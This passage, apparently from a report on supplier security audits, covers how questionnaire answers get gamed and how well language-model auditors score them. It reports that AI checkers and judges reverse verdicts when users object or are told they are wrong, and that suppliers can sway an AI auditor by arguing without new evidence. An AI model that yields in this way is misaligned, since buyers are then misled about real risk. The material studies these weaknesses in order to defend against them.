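Some questions don't apply to every supplier. A supplier with no offices can't describe its door locks, and without a "not applicable" option it has to give a false answer. But if the scoring leaves out questions marked "not applicable", a supplier can raise its score by marking its failures that way. A supplier that meets 12 of 18 requirements scores 67%. If it marks four of its six failures as not applicable, it scores 12 out of 14, or 86%. The auditor can prevent this by requiring a reason for each "not applicable" answer and deciding whether to accept it. A "don't know" option also helps, because people who are unsure will otherwise guess.

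Publishing the scoring rule helps honest suppliers. A supplier that uses multi-factor authentication only on its firewall would learn that this counts as a "no", and one that fails could check the auditor's reasoning. But suppliers can then also work on improving their scores instead of their security.

Finally, the auditor can require each answer to name its evidence, such as a log, a ticket or a test report. The person answering then has to look something up, and anyone who lies has to invent a record too. The requirement takes more time for both sides, and some suppliers will respond with many loosely related documents. The documents give the auditor something definite to check, though they aren't independent evidence.

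### One question in three versions

Suppose a supplier installed 40 critical patches last quarter. The 10 on its public-facing servers took an average of 6 days and the 30 on its internal servers took 54, so the overall average was 42 days. The supplier's policy sets a target of 30 days. The table shows what a respondent could write if they were careless, slanting the answer, or lying.

| Question | Careless | Slanting | Lying |
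|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you manage vulnerabilities?" | "Yes." | "Yes, we scan monthly under a board-approved policy." | "Yes, we fix every critical flaw within days." |
| "How many days did critical patches take last quarter?" | "30", copied from the policy | "6 on our public-facing servers" | "9" |
| The same question, with the system export attached | "30", with an export that gives 42 | "6", with an export of the public-facing servers only | "9", with an export from which someone has deleted the slow patches |

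When the question is general, the careless and slanted answers are both true, but the buyer can't learn from either that internal patches take nearly eight weeks. Even the liar gains little, because a plain yes would probably have scored just as high.

Asking for a number makes the careless and lying answers provably false. It helps less with the slanting answer, which is still true. An attentive reader would notice the qualifier "on our public-facing servers", but a form that accepts only a number would record only the 6.

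With the export, an AI auditor can catch the careless answer immediately by recalculating the average. It can catch the slanted answer only if it knows how many servers there should be, which is a good reason to ask for that number elsewhere in the questionnaire. The liar can still avoid detection, but only by falsifying a record, which is much harder to explain afterwards as a misunderstanding.

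Another problem with all three versions is that the average covers only patches the supplier installed. If five more critical flaws have been open for 200 days, the honest answer is still 42, and a supplier could improve its average by never installing the difficult patches. It would be better to request a list of every critical flaw that was open on any server at any time last quarter, with the date the supplier found it and the date it fixed it, if it has.

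### How people answer questions about their own AI systems

The EU AI Act is a good test of questionnaire design because companies that provide or deploy AI systems must classify those systems themselves, as *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains. The law bans some uses, imposes heavy duties on "high-risk" ones, and imposes few on the rest. A company that puts its system in too low a risk category may skip most of the safeguards.

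Tao and colleagues found 45 compliance checkers online in September 2025 and studied the 12 that were publicly accessible, reasonably popular, based on the final law and able to carry out an assessment. Two annotators separately coded each tool's features and inputs, then settled their differences by discussion. The researchers also wrote six fictional cases, including a CV-screening system, a shop's chatbot and a spam filter, and ran each through the eight tools that use questionnaires, which produced 48 reports.

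None of the 12 tools visibly checked whether a user's answers made sense before reaching a legal conclusion. The tools most often covered topics that a few questions can settle. Ten dealt with prohibited uses and ten with high-risk classification, but only four or five covered each of the duties that require evidence, such as data governance, record-keeping and cybersecurity.

Tao and colleagues did not calculate how often the tools agreed about the same system, but their examples show that wording alone could produce disagreement. The TÜV Risk Navigator had a question about "real-time biometric identification" and classified any yes as a prohibited use. The question in TRAIL ML's checker was limited to such identification in public places for law enforcement, which is much closer to the actual ban. A private company with a lawful system would therefore get a "prohibited" verdict from the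 TÜV tool if it answered accurately, and could continue only by choosing "none of the practices mentioned". Respondents who learn that an accurate answer gives the wrong result may answer the next question less carefully.

A chatbot-based checker classified one system as prohibited when running on GPT-4o and as high-risk, the correct answer, when running on GPT-5. In another conversation, a checker changed its answer from "prohibited" to "high-risk" after the user objected. The user was right, but a company whose system really was prohibited could object in the same way.

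Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025), in *Self-Service or Not?*, studied the people giving the answers. They built a web questionnaire for classifying AI systems under the Act, had two legal experts check it, and tested it with 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff. Researchers watched 11 of them classify real systems from their own work, and the other 67 completed it on their own.

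Several of the people observed misread the questions about prohibited uses. They considered how someone might misuse their system, but the law applies to its intended use. Such errors make a system look worse than it is and lead to false fails. Others struggled with "safety component", a term that the AI Act and EU machinery law define differently. An engineer who knows the machinery definition could confidently give the wrong answer. Some people who were unsure of an answer gave one anyway.

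Of the 67 who worked alone, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine of them named the same question, which asks whether any of about 20 other EU product laws requires an outside assessment of the system. Few engineers could be expected to know the answer. Users opened definitions and worked examples most often, and the researchers found that links to the legal text were the least effective form of help. Users rated access to an expert very highly, but only six clicked for an expert's contact details.

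Schnitzer and colleagues did not have the correct answers for the participants' systems, so they could not calculate an error rate. Still, the participants had little reason to deceive a research tool, and they had more help than most suppliers get. Better definitions and examples would prevent some of their mistakes, but the threat of a penalty would not help someone who has misunderstood the question.

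### Having a language model write the questions

An auditor may want to have a language model write the questionnaire as well as score it. In *Survey question evaluation at scale*, Roberts, Sturgis and colleagues (2026) tested a closely related skill, finding faults in draft questions. Graduate students wrote 118 survey questions. The students, GPT-4 and an expert with more than 20 years' experience then each checked the questions against a standard list of 27 possible problems, such as vague wording, missing answer options and asking two things at once.

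GPT-4 found an average of 3.5 problems per question, the students 6.3 and the expert 12.1. GPT-4 caught 24% of the expert-flagged problems that push answers in one direction, while the students caught 51%. These problems include hard-to-remember facts, sensitive topics and wording that implies a socially acceptable answer. GPT-4 was especially likely to miss sensitive wording and implied acceptable answers, which invite *social desirability bias*, people's tendency to give answers that make them look good.

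The expert's list is an imperfect standard. On a subset of 30 questions, three experts agreed with one another on only about 72% of the individual checks, and Roberts and colleagues warn that the main expert may have flagged too much. Results also varied by model. On the same 30 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 62% of the bias problems and GPT-4 caught 21%. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its result is a poor guide to what current models can do.

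Social desirability deserves more attention in an audit than in most surveys, because nearly every question in a compliance questionnaire has an obviously respectable answer, and a contract may depend on giving it. A model that overlooks this could easily write many clear questions to which every supplier says yes.

An auditor can guard against that by testing each draft question before sending it. One way is to describe a supplier that lacks the control, then ask a model to write the most favourable answer the supplier could give without lying. If that answer would score as well as one from a supplier that has the control, the question needs rewriting. "Do you manage vulnerabilities?" fails this test. A person who knows the subject should still review the questions, because the model may miss some evasions.

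### What suppliers do once they know the scoring rule

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives an example from school admissions. The number of books in a child's home predicts success at school, so an admissions system might reasonably use it. Once parents know the system does, they can fill an attic with unread books. The child is no better prepared, and the number of books no longer predicts success.

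They model this as a game in two moves. An assessor publishes a rule f that gives each applicant a verdict of +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). An applicant with features x can then change them to y at a cost c(x, y), and picks the y that maximises

f(y) − c(x, y)

Going from −1 to +1 is worth 2, so a rejected applicant changes its features only if it can get accepted for less than 2. The assessor wants verdicts that are right about the original x, so it should choose a rule that accounts for these changes.

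Suppose a buyer scores each supplier from 0 to 10 on two things, its written policies and how fast it patches, and passes any supplier with a total of 12 or more. An extra point for policies costs the supplier $1,000 in staff time, and an extra point for patching costs $20,000 in staff and tools. The contract is worth $50,000 to the supplier.

| Supplier | Policies | Patching | Total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
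| Well run | 5 | 8 | 13 | Pass |
| Badly run, before it knows the rule | 5 | 3 | 8 | Fail |
| Badly run, after spending $4,000 on policies | 9 | 3 | 12 | Pass |

Getting the four missing points through faster patching would have cost $80,000, more than the contract is worth. The buyer could raise the pass mark to 16. The badly run supplier would then need full marks for policies and three more points for patching, which would cost $65,000 in total, so it would give up. But the well-run supplier would have to spend $3,000 on policies that nobody needs.

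The buyer could instead ignore policies and pass any supplier that scores at least 5 for patching. The well-run supplier passes without spending anything. The badly run one can pass by spending $40,000 on faster patching, which is worth doing and makes it safer.

Hardt and colleagues treat every such change as gaming. According to *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026), later researchers, starting with Kleinberg and Raghavan in 2019, also considered applicants who can really improve. Whether applicants improve depends largely on how much improving costs compared with gaming. In the model in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), everyone who responds to the rule games it once improvement is expensive enough. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) models how today's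 criteria affect the cost of gaming future ones. For example, if enough buyers reward written policies, somebody will sell ready-made ones.

The wording is usually the easiest part of a questionnaire to change. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) notes that scenarios on the border between the Act's limited-risk and minimal-risk categories can fall into either one depending on the choice of keywords.

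The patching example also assumes that the buyer can see how fast the supplier patches. If the buyer sees only what the supplier reports, the supplier can turn a 3 into a 5 by typing it, and the only deterrent is the expected penalty for a false answer. Evidence requirements and spot checks matter because they make the reported figure almost as hard to change as the actual patching speed.

Hardt and colleagues point out that secret rules leak and that outsiders can often work them out from the verdicts. A provider that can resubmit its answers ten times, as in the Cloud Security Alliance's scheme, has ten chances to work out the rule. A buyer can safely publish what it will measure and how much each item counts, as long as it doesn't reveal which answers it will verify.

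### Answers drafted by AI

Suppliers now use language models too. In Loopio's survey, 79% of teams said they had used generative AI to respond to bids in 2025, up from 34% two years earlier. Teams used it to generate specific answers (62%) and to write first drafts (52%). Loopio sells software for this work, and its survey covers bids in general, not only security questionnaires. Still, a buyer should assume that a model helped write most of the free text suppliers send.

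The best evidence on how this affects the value of free text comes from online hiring. On Freelancer.com, workers bid for small jobs with a price and a short written proposal. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) measured how closely proposals for coding jobs matched the job description. Before language models came into wide use, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored raised a worker's chance of getting the job as much as cutting the price by $26. Tailoring also predicted whether the worker would complete the job. Once the models were widely used, tailoring no longer predicted completion, and employers became much less willing to pay for it. Good proposals had taken effort, which able workers were more willing to make, and AI made that effort unnecessary.

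In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied more than five million cover letters from the same site, written before and after it introduced an AI writing tool in April 2023. The correlation between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52%. It also fell for letters that workers wrote without the tool, because employers couldn't tell which letters had been written with it. Most workers submitted the AI's draft with little or no editing. Employers began to rely more on workers' past record on the site, which may favour established workers over newcomers.

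The comparison with cover letters is imperfect, because a cover letter is partly meant to show effort, while an answer about backups is supposed to state a fact. Still, buyers have also treated detail as a sign of truth. An answer that named a schedule, a responsible team and an exception used to suggest that the writer knew the control, but a language model can now supply all three for a control that doesn't exist.

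Suppose that 70% of 1,000 suppliers have a control, and that without AI, 90% of those with it and 30% of those without it would write a convincing answer. That gives 630 true convincing answers and 90 false ones, so a convincing answer is true 88% of the time. If AI raises the two rates to 98% and 80%, there are 686 true convincing answers and 240 false ones, and a convincing answer is true 74% of the time. The buyer then gets better-written answers from almost every supplier but learns very little from them, because 70% of all suppliers have the control anyway.

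AI drafting can also make answers more accurate. An assistant with access to the supplier's patching records could report the actual patching time of 42 days, where a hurried salesperson would have copied the 30 days in the policy. A ban on AI drafting would be hard to enforce because tools for detecting AI-written text are unreliable, as Cui and colleagues note, and it would mainly burden honest suppliers. Buyers can instead ask suppliers to name the record behind each answer and the employee who checked the answer against it.

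## Having a language model score the answers

An AI auditor can misjudge suppliers' answers even if every supplier answers honestly. Two studies from 2026 tested how well language models score answers that aren't meant to mislead, and the models erred in opposite directions. In the simulated supplier assessment by Pinto and colleagues, the models rated the risk lower than security professionals did. In Muth and Margraf's test on a German security standard, the models wrongly failed a fictional company on most of the requirements it had met.

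### From answers to a verdict

The auditor starts with a *rubric*, which describes what earns each score. For reviews of access rights, a rubric might give 0 for no reviews, 1 for a written policy alone, 2 for reviews of some accounts, and 3 for dated records of reviews covering all accounts. Without a rubric, each model or person has to decide what a middle score means.

If the supplier has also sent documents, software searches them for passages relevant to each requirement, a step called *retrieval*. Muth and Margraf combined a keyword search, which found exact terms such as the number of a requirement, with a search by meaning, which could match "access rights" to a passage about user permissions. The model then read the passages and gave a verdict that cited them. If the search misses the relevant passage, the model has to judge without it.

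The software then combines the item scores into an overall score. The simplest way is to average them, but an average can hide a serious gap. A supplier with a risk rating of 1 on 17 controls and 10 on backups averages 1.5, so a buyer who accepts any average of 4 or below would sign with it. A separate limit for critical controls prevents this.

Using the worst score instead of the average lets one exaggerated rating determine the result. Under IT-Grundschutz, the German standard, a computer system generally inherits the highest protection need of any business process that depends on it, so exaggerating the need of one process can raise the rating of every system it depends on. In Muth and Margraf's test, 60 components had only a normal need for availability, and the best model identified about 4% of them. The inheritance rule may have contributed to that result, though the models' original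 ratings were also too high.

Finally, the auditor can run the model several times, because it may score the same answer differently on each run. Repetition averages out random variation, but it can't remove an error that the model makes every time. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured how strongly the errors of repeated votes were correlated. For Qwen3 models the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97, and for the stronger MiniMax models it was 0.66 to 0.71. The number of independent votes that n correlated votes are worth is

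n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.95, five votes are worth 1.04 independent ones, and at 0.7 they are worth 1.3. Five runs that agree are therefore weak evidence that the verdict is right.

### Five models and 50 professionals

Pinto and colleagues had the models and the professionals rate the risk in the supplier's 18 answers from 0 to 10, without a rubric.

One answer was about the software inventory that is only 85% complete. The supplier described it as "well-established and effectively maintained", said it ensured "comprehensive control", and added that staff updated it by hand. The professionals and most of the models rated this the riskiest of the 18 answers.

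| Answer | Range of the five models | Models' average | All professionals | Senior professionals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software inventory, 85% complete | 3.2–5.8 | 4.3 | 5.5 | 6.2 |
| Monthly scans for vulnerabilities | 1.8–4.6 | 2.6 | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| Yearly security training | 2.4–4.0 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Hardware inventory, 98% complete | 0.6–1.8 | 1.2 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| All 18 answers | 1.5–2.9 | 1.94 | 3.60 | 3.87 |

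The models' average rating was below the professionals' on every answer. The 32 senior and specialist staff gave the highest ratings overall, and the other 18 participants averaged 3.12. ChatGPT 5 was the most cautious model, averaging 2.92, and the difference between it and those 18 participants could be due to chance (p = 0.32). The other four models averaged between 1.50 and 1.87.

Pinto and colleagues conclude that language models systematically underestimate risk, but their benchmark is human opinion, which varied widely. The typical standard deviation for an answer was 2.44 points, so on an answer that averaged 3.6, individual ratings of 1 or 6 were not unusual. Only 21 of the 50 participants worked in information security, and most of the others worked in infrastructure, software or data. Because the supplier is invented, there are no breach records or inspection results to show whether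 the models were too lenient or the professionals too cautious.

The models and the professionals agreed much better about which answers were riskier. The correlation between their average ratings was 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. Much of that agreement comes from the software inventory, which both groups rated far above everything else. Across the other 17 answers, the correlation is about 0.66.

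Suppose the buyer follows up on every answer with an average rating above 4. Based on the senior professionals' ratings, the buyer would follow up on five answers, on software inventory, vulnerability management, data recovery, training and the supplier's own suppliers. Based on the models' ratings, the buyer would follow up only on software inventory. But if the buyer lowers the limit for the models to 2.4, their ratings lead to the same five answers. In this case the models are lenient mostly because they use lower numbers on the scale, and the buyer could correct for that by moving the limit. This is only an improvement if the senior professionals are right.

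### A company that met 82% of its requirements

Muth and Margraf had something closer to a correct answer. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security had written a complete set of documents for a fictional manufacturer, RecPlast, to show companies what an IT-Grundschutz certification involves. The office's experts recorded whether RecPlast met each of 3,497 requirements, partially met it, did not meet it, or did not need to meet it. For each requirement, Muth and Margraf's software retrieved passages from RecPlast's documents, and a language model chose one of the four verdicts.

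| | Yes | No | Partially | Dispensable | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' record | 2,854 | 97 | 166 | 380 | |
| GPT-4.1 | 1,212 | 1,634 | 389 | 262 | 32% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1,125 | 1,477 | 354 | 541 | 21% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1,247 | 1,457 | 384 | 409 | 19% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 249 | 2,143 | 709 | 396 | at most 26% |

The 26% for Claude Haiku 4.5 is an upper limit calculated from the counts in its row. A program that answered "yes" every time would have scored 82%, far higher than any of these models, because RecPlast met 2,854 of the 3,497 requirements. It would still have been useless for auditing, because it would have missed all 97 failures.

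According to Muth and Margraf, the models could find relevant passages but could not distinguish mentions of a security measure from proof that the company had implemented it. For example, "backups must be tested every quarter" is a rule, while "on 3 March we restored the order database in five hours" is evidence that someone followed it. A model that accepts the rule as proof will pass companies that have only written policies, but a model that requires such evidence will fail companies that test their backups every quarter and don't record the details in their documents.

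The available verdicts probably made the second error more common. The models could not answer "the documents don't show this", so "no" was the obvious answer for a requirement with no evidence. If an AI auditor can report missing evidence separately, the buyer can ask the supplier about it, whereas after a "no" the supplier may simply lose the contract.

Strictness doesn't fully explain the scores, however. If GPT-4.1's verdicts were shuffled randomly among the requirements, about 31% would still match the experts' record, mainly because 35% of its verdicts and 82% of the experts' were "yes". GPT-4.1's actual score was hardly better, at 32%. The other two models with reported scores did worse than their own shuffled verdicts would have done (30% and 32%). A judge that was merely strict would beat shuffling, because the requirements it passed would be more likely than average to be met. Some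 of the errors may therefore have come from elsewhere in the system, such as retrieval of the wrong passages.

### Why the errors went in opposite directions

The two studies differ in almost everything that could matter, including the models, the task, the scale and the standard of comparison, and neither isolates a cause. Several explanations are plausible, and other research makes it possible to test some of them.

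#### A tendency to believe

People usually assume that others are telling the truth, and language models may too. Markowitz and Hancock's *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans* (2024) had people and early chatbots judge whether statements were honest. People rated 59% to 64% of them as honest, and the chatbots rated 67% to 99% as honest. Neither group was good at spotting lies, and the people's accuracy was close to chance.

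*Reasoning Isn't Enough* (Barkett, Long and Thakur, 2025) repeated the test with eight newer models and 200 hotel reviews, half of them written by people who had made up their stay. Models that reason step by step before answering classified 59% of the reviews as truthful on average, compared with 71% for similar models that don't. This tendency to accept false reviews would fit Pinto and colleagues' result, since a model that accepts a flattering answer as true will rate it as low risk.

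But it doesn't fit Muth and Margraf's. In Jittham's *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), which used the same collection of reviews, GPT-4.1 was the most credulous of six models, labeling 92.5% of the reviews truthful and catching only 14% of the fakes. Yet it answered "yes" for just 35% of RecPlast's requirements, when 82% deserved it. A tendency to believe statements can't by itself explain both results. A model can accept everything in a security policy as true and still correctly conclude that the policy doesn't prove anyone follows it.

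The tendency also varies widely between models and prompts. In Jittham's test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet called only 30.5% of the reviews truthful, so it rejected most of the genuine ones too. With a more neutral prompt from Barkett and colleagues and a different sample of reviews, it called 66.5% truthful.

Telling a model to be suspicious can make it believe less without making it more accurate. When Barkett and colleagues asked neutrally whether the writer was lying, Claude 3.5 Haiku rated 79.5% of the reviews as truthful. That fell to 65.5% when the prompt warned of possible deception, and to 55.5% when it said that half the reviews were deceptive. Its accuracy also fell, from 62.5% to 58.5% and then 55.5%. With OpenAI's o3, the warning raised accuracy from 67% to 74.5%. An auditor who adds "be sceptical" to the prompt should check whether it makes the model more accurate.

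Asking a model to reconsider its verdict is also risky. Jittham had six models list reasons for and against their first verdict before deciding again, and the share of reviews they believed rose by 2.5 to 7.5 percentage points in every model. When Jittham instead told the models they were wrong, regardless of their answers, they changed 15% to 34% of their verdicts, and average accuracy fell by about six points. A supplier that can argue with the AI auditor after seeing the verdict has a fair chance of changing it without any new evidence.

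#### A general leniency in judging

Models may also be lenient when they check work that nobody is making claims about. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested models that checked feedback on 366 faulty programs written by high school students. The models recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Letting a minority of the models veto a pass reduced this leniency more than a majority vote did, but it couldn't make up for how rarely any single model noticed a fault.

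*OSReward* (2026) had models decide whether an AI agent had finished a task on a computer. In about two-thirds of all their errors, the models accepted an incomplete task as done, and this was the most common error for every model tested. A few models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku, were too strict overall. Claude Haiku 4.5 was also by far the strictest model in Muth and Margraf's test, so the choice of models may explain part of the difference between the two compliance studies. But within each study, all the models leaned the same way (five in Pinto and colleagues' study and four in Muth and Margraf's), which suggests that the task also matters.

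#### The share of requirements that the company meets

Even a judge with fixed error rates looks lenient with a weak company and strict with a strong one, as Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) explain in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Suppose a model wrongly passes 30% of unmet requirements and wrongly fails 10% of the ones that the company meets. If the company meets a share θ of its requirements, the model will on average pass

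0.9θ + 0.3(1 − θ)

of them. For a company that meets half of its requirements this gives 60%, which is too generous. For one that meets 82%, it gives 79%, which is slightly too harsh. The two kinds of error cancel out at 75%.

This could make models look strict with RecPlast, which met most of its requirements, but the effect is far too small. GPT-4.1 answered "yes" for 35% of the requirements, not 79%. Even if all 1,212 of those verdicts were right, it would have identified only 42% of the requirements that RecPlast met.

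#### Differences between the tasks

The most likely explanation is the difference in what the models were given. Pinto and colleagues' models read a complete answer in which the supplier said it had the control, then rated the remaining risk on a scale with no definitions. A low rating was a natural response to such an answer. Muth and Margraf's models received a requirement and whatever passages the search had found, and had to decide whether the passages proved that the company met the requirement. When the passages did not address the requirement, the models would naturally give a strict verdict.

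Researchers could test this by having the same model judge the same company in both ways. They could also have a person choose the right passages for a few hundred of RecPlast's requirements. If the model still failed most of them, retrieval would not be the cause.

### Agreement with legal experts

*AIReg-Bench* is the most encouraging of the compliance tests. It used GPT-4.1 mini to write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional AI systems in areas such as hiring, credit scoring and exam supervision. Each excerpt covered one article of the EU AI Act, such as the one on human oversight or the one on data governance. *AIReg-Bench* steered a third of the excerpts towards compliance and put a subtle violation in each of the others.

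Six people with legal training, from a law student to qualified lawyers, then scored the excerpts from 1 (very low probability of compliance) to 5 (very high). Three of them scored each excerpt. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.651 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Two of the six had strong and opposite leanings, and leaving them out would have raised the figure to 0.786. One excerpt about a credit-scoring system got a 1 from one expert and a 5 from the other two.

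Ten models scored the same excerpts, and the researchers compared each score with the median of the three expert scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest, matching the median exactly on 60% of the 120 excerpts and differing by more than one point on only seven. Its agreement with the experts was 0.863 on a similar scale that gives more weight to large differences.

Five of the ten models scored higher than the experts on average and five scored lower, which suggests that language models have no general tendency to be lenient or strict in compliance work. OpenAI's o3 mini was too generous on 54% of the excerpts and too harsh on under 2%, while the larger o3 was too harsh about twice as often as it was too generous.

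The researchers also tried to make GPT-4o score less generously by telling it to be "harsh but fair". Its scores went from an average of 0.46 points above the experts' to 0.13 above, but its agreement with the experts also fell, from 0.775 to 0.722. Like Claude 3.5 Haiku with the hotel reviews, it became stricter without getting better at telling good cases from bad ones. Removing the text of the law lowered agreement more, to 0.654.

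These excerpts are easier to judge than real documentation because the model that invented the violations was told not to use lies or missing details. The fictional company therefore discloses every fault, and the AI auditor only has to recognise it. A real company with poor human oversight may leave that weakness out of its documentation. *AIReg-Bench* does show that a good model can read a complete and honest description much as a lawyer would, which is a necessary skill for an AI auditor.

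*AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* tests a different task, sorting AI systems into the Act's risk categories. It contains 339 short scenarios written by a language model, and its creators tried it on a small model, Mistral Small 3.2, that could look up articles of the Act. The model recognised 89% of the prohibited systems and 88% of the high-risk ones, but only 29% of the minimal-risk ones. It put most of the remaining minimal-risk systems in a higher category, usually limited risk. The creators think this is because the Act describes prohibited and high-risk systems in detail but contains little about minimal-risk ones, so the model had no suitable article to look up.

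The correct answers in this benchmark come from the prompt that produced each scenario, not from legal experts. The creators point out that some are debatable. One scenario, labeled "high-risk", describes a system that manipulates social media content to influence voters. Such a system could well be illegal, so a model that answered "prohibited" would lose a point for what may be the better answer.

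### Newer models

All of these compliance studies used models from 2024 and 2025. Pinto and colleagues tested some of the strongest models of 2025, including ChatGPT 5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Muth and Margraf mostly chose small or cheap models that a medium-sized company could afford, so their 32% is a poor guide to how the best current models would score on the same requirements.

More recent tests of models as judges, outside compliance, show clear improvement in some respects. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) compares judges from 2024 and 2026. In one set of tests, the median 2026 judge gave the same verdict 99% of the time when the prompt was unchanged. After one kind of change that should have made no difference, however, its verdict stayed the same only 65% of the time. Wording can also change verdicts in compliance audits. *When the Judge Changes, So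 Does the Measurement* found that more accurate judges were less biased, but not free of bias.

High consistency makes repeated runs less useful. If a model gives the same verdict 99% of the time, running it five times mostly repeats the first verdict. Consistency also removes a warning sign, because when an older model gave different verdicts on the same case, the variation showed that the case was difficult for it.

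### Calibrating the AI auditor

Whether an AI auditor is too lenient or too strict depends on the model, the prompt, the documents and the suppliers, so a buyer can't infer this about its own auditor from any of these studies. The buyer can measure it through *calibration*, which means running the auditor on cases with known outcomes and counting its errors. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most existing systems instead treat a model's verdicts as the truth or adjust them by rule of thumb.

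The best test cases are companies that filled in a questionnaire before someone inspected them. The AI auditor gets the questionnaire, and the inspection provides the correct verdict. Labels cost less if experts read only the questionnaire, but then the experts can't expose false answers.

Companies that failed an inspection are especially useful and usually harder to find. Even RecPlast, with 3,497 requirements, includes only 97 clear failures. If an AI auditor correctly fails all of 30 non-compliant companies, its actual false pass rate could still be as high as about 10%. If it wrongly passes six of the 30, the actual rate could plausibly be between 10% and 37%. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten cases of each kind, then adding more of whichever kind contributes most to the uncertainty.

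The buyer should then report the false pass rate (the share of non-compliant companies that pass) separately from the false fail rate (the share of compliant companies that fail). A single accuracy figure hides the difference between them. For example, the program that always answers "yes" has a false pass rate of 100% and a false fail rate of zero.

Both rates depend on where the buyer sets the pass mark. Suppose an AI auditor rates risk from 0 to 10, 70 of every 100 suppliers are compliant, and calibration gives these results:

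| A supplier passes with a rating of | False pass rate | False fail rate | False passes per 100 suppliers | False fails per 100 suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or below | 10% | 40% | 3 | 28 |
| 3 or below | 20% | 20% | 6 | 14 |
| 4 or below | 40% | 10% | 12 | 7 |

A pass mark of 4 makes the fewest errors, 19 per 100 suppliers, while a pass mark of 2 makes 31. But the errors don't all cost the same. For a hospital that shares patient records, a false pass might cost $200,000 on average and a false fail $20,000, mostly for finding and checking another supplier. The expected cost per 100 suppliers is then:

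- $1.16 million with a pass mark of 2 (3 × $200,000 + 28 × $20,000)
- $1.48 million with a pass mark of 3
- $2.54 million with a pass mark of 4

The hospital should choose a pass mark of 2, although that produces the most errors. A company that buys brochure printing might lose only $20,000 from a false pass. Its expected costs are $620,000, $400,000 and $380,000, so it should choose 4. The same AI auditor with the same scores can suit both buyers if each sets its own pass mark, but a vendor that ships it with a fixed one makes that choice for them.

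Calibration can also correct an estimate for a whole group of suppliers. With a pass mark of 3, the AI auditor passes 62 of 100 suppliers on average, although 70 are compliant. If P is the share that passed, FP the false pass rate and FF the false fail rate, the corrected share of compliant suppliers is

(P − FP) / (1 − FP − FF)

which here gives (0.62 − 0.20) / 0.60 = 70%. In *Beyond Consensus*, a related correction that used a small set of human labels brought the largest error in the estimated share of valid feedback down to 1.2 percentage points. The correction helps a regulator or insurer that wants to know how many companies comply, but it can't tell a buyer which of the 62 suppliers passed by mistake.

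The correction also fails if the verdicts are unrelated to the facts. A non-compliant company is then as likely to pass as a compliant one, so FP and FF add up to 1 and the formula divides by zero. GPT-4.1's results on RecPlast were close to this, and no choice of pass mark would have fixed the problem. Pinto and colleagues' models are better candidates for calibration because they ranked the 18 answers much as the professionals did.

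Lee and colleagues' correction still works if the share of compliant suppliers changes, but not if the AI auditor's error rates have changed since they were measured. A new model version, a reworded prompt or a new questionnaire can change those rates. They can also change because suppliers learn what scores well, even if the buyer changes nothing. A buyer can detect such changes by setting aside some inspected cases, adding recent ones each year, and running the AI auditor on them again before relying on its next verdicts.

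## Testing how far wording alone changes the verdict

Calibration requires cases with known outcomes, which are scarce. A buyer can test an AI auditor's sensitivity to framing without them, by giving it two descriptions of the same facts and seeing whether the verdict changes. If one description passes and the other fails, one of the verdicts is wrong, even if nobody knows which.

### Writing the test pairs

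For each test case, the buyer first writes a fact sheet containing everything the supplier will disclose about a control. Someone then turns the fact sheet into two answers, one plain and one as favourable as the facts allow. The two may differ in wording, order and emphasis, but they must make the same claims. A pair about access reviews could look like this:

| Text | Content |
|---|---|
| Fact sheet | The company reviews employees' accounts twice a year, most recently in March. It does not review contractors' accounts, which are 15% of the total. |
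| Plain answer | "We do not review contractors' accounts, which are 15% of the total. We review employees' accounts twice a year, most recently in March." |
| Favourable answer | "Our strong access governance programme reviews 85% of all accounts twice a year, most recently in March. Only contractors' accounts fall outside it." |
| Unsuitable answer | The favourable answer, plus "We are extending the programme to contractors." |

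The unsuitable answer mentions a plan that isn't on the fact sheet, so an AI auditor could reasonably score it higher. An answer that didn't mention contractors would also be unsuitable. Suppliers do leave gaps out of their answers, but a test that allows omissions measures how well the AI auditor handles missing information rather than wording.

People who write favourable answers are poor judges of whether they have added any claims, so someone else should list the claims in both answers, compare the lists, and then check them against the fact sheet. Software can do part of this work. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) produced 510 versions of résumés for 102 invented job applicants. A program checked whether each version had lost a required fact or added an unsupported skill, and rejected only five.

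Such a program can check names, numbers and skills, but one word can change the meaning of an answer, so a person should judge whether the meaning has changed. For example, "We generally install critical patches within 30 days" allows exceptions that "We install critical patches within 30 days" does not.

### Measuring the noise

Some verdicts will change even when the wording doesn't. To measure this noise, the buyer should run every plain answer through the auditor a second time, with the same prompt and settings, and count how many verdicts change.

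Noise varies between models. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini changed about 14% of their verdicts on a rerun. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 6.4% of its verdicts even with its temperature, the setting that controls randomness, at zero. A newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, was steadier in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), where it judged each of 774 cases eight times and gave the same verdict every time in 91.1% of them.

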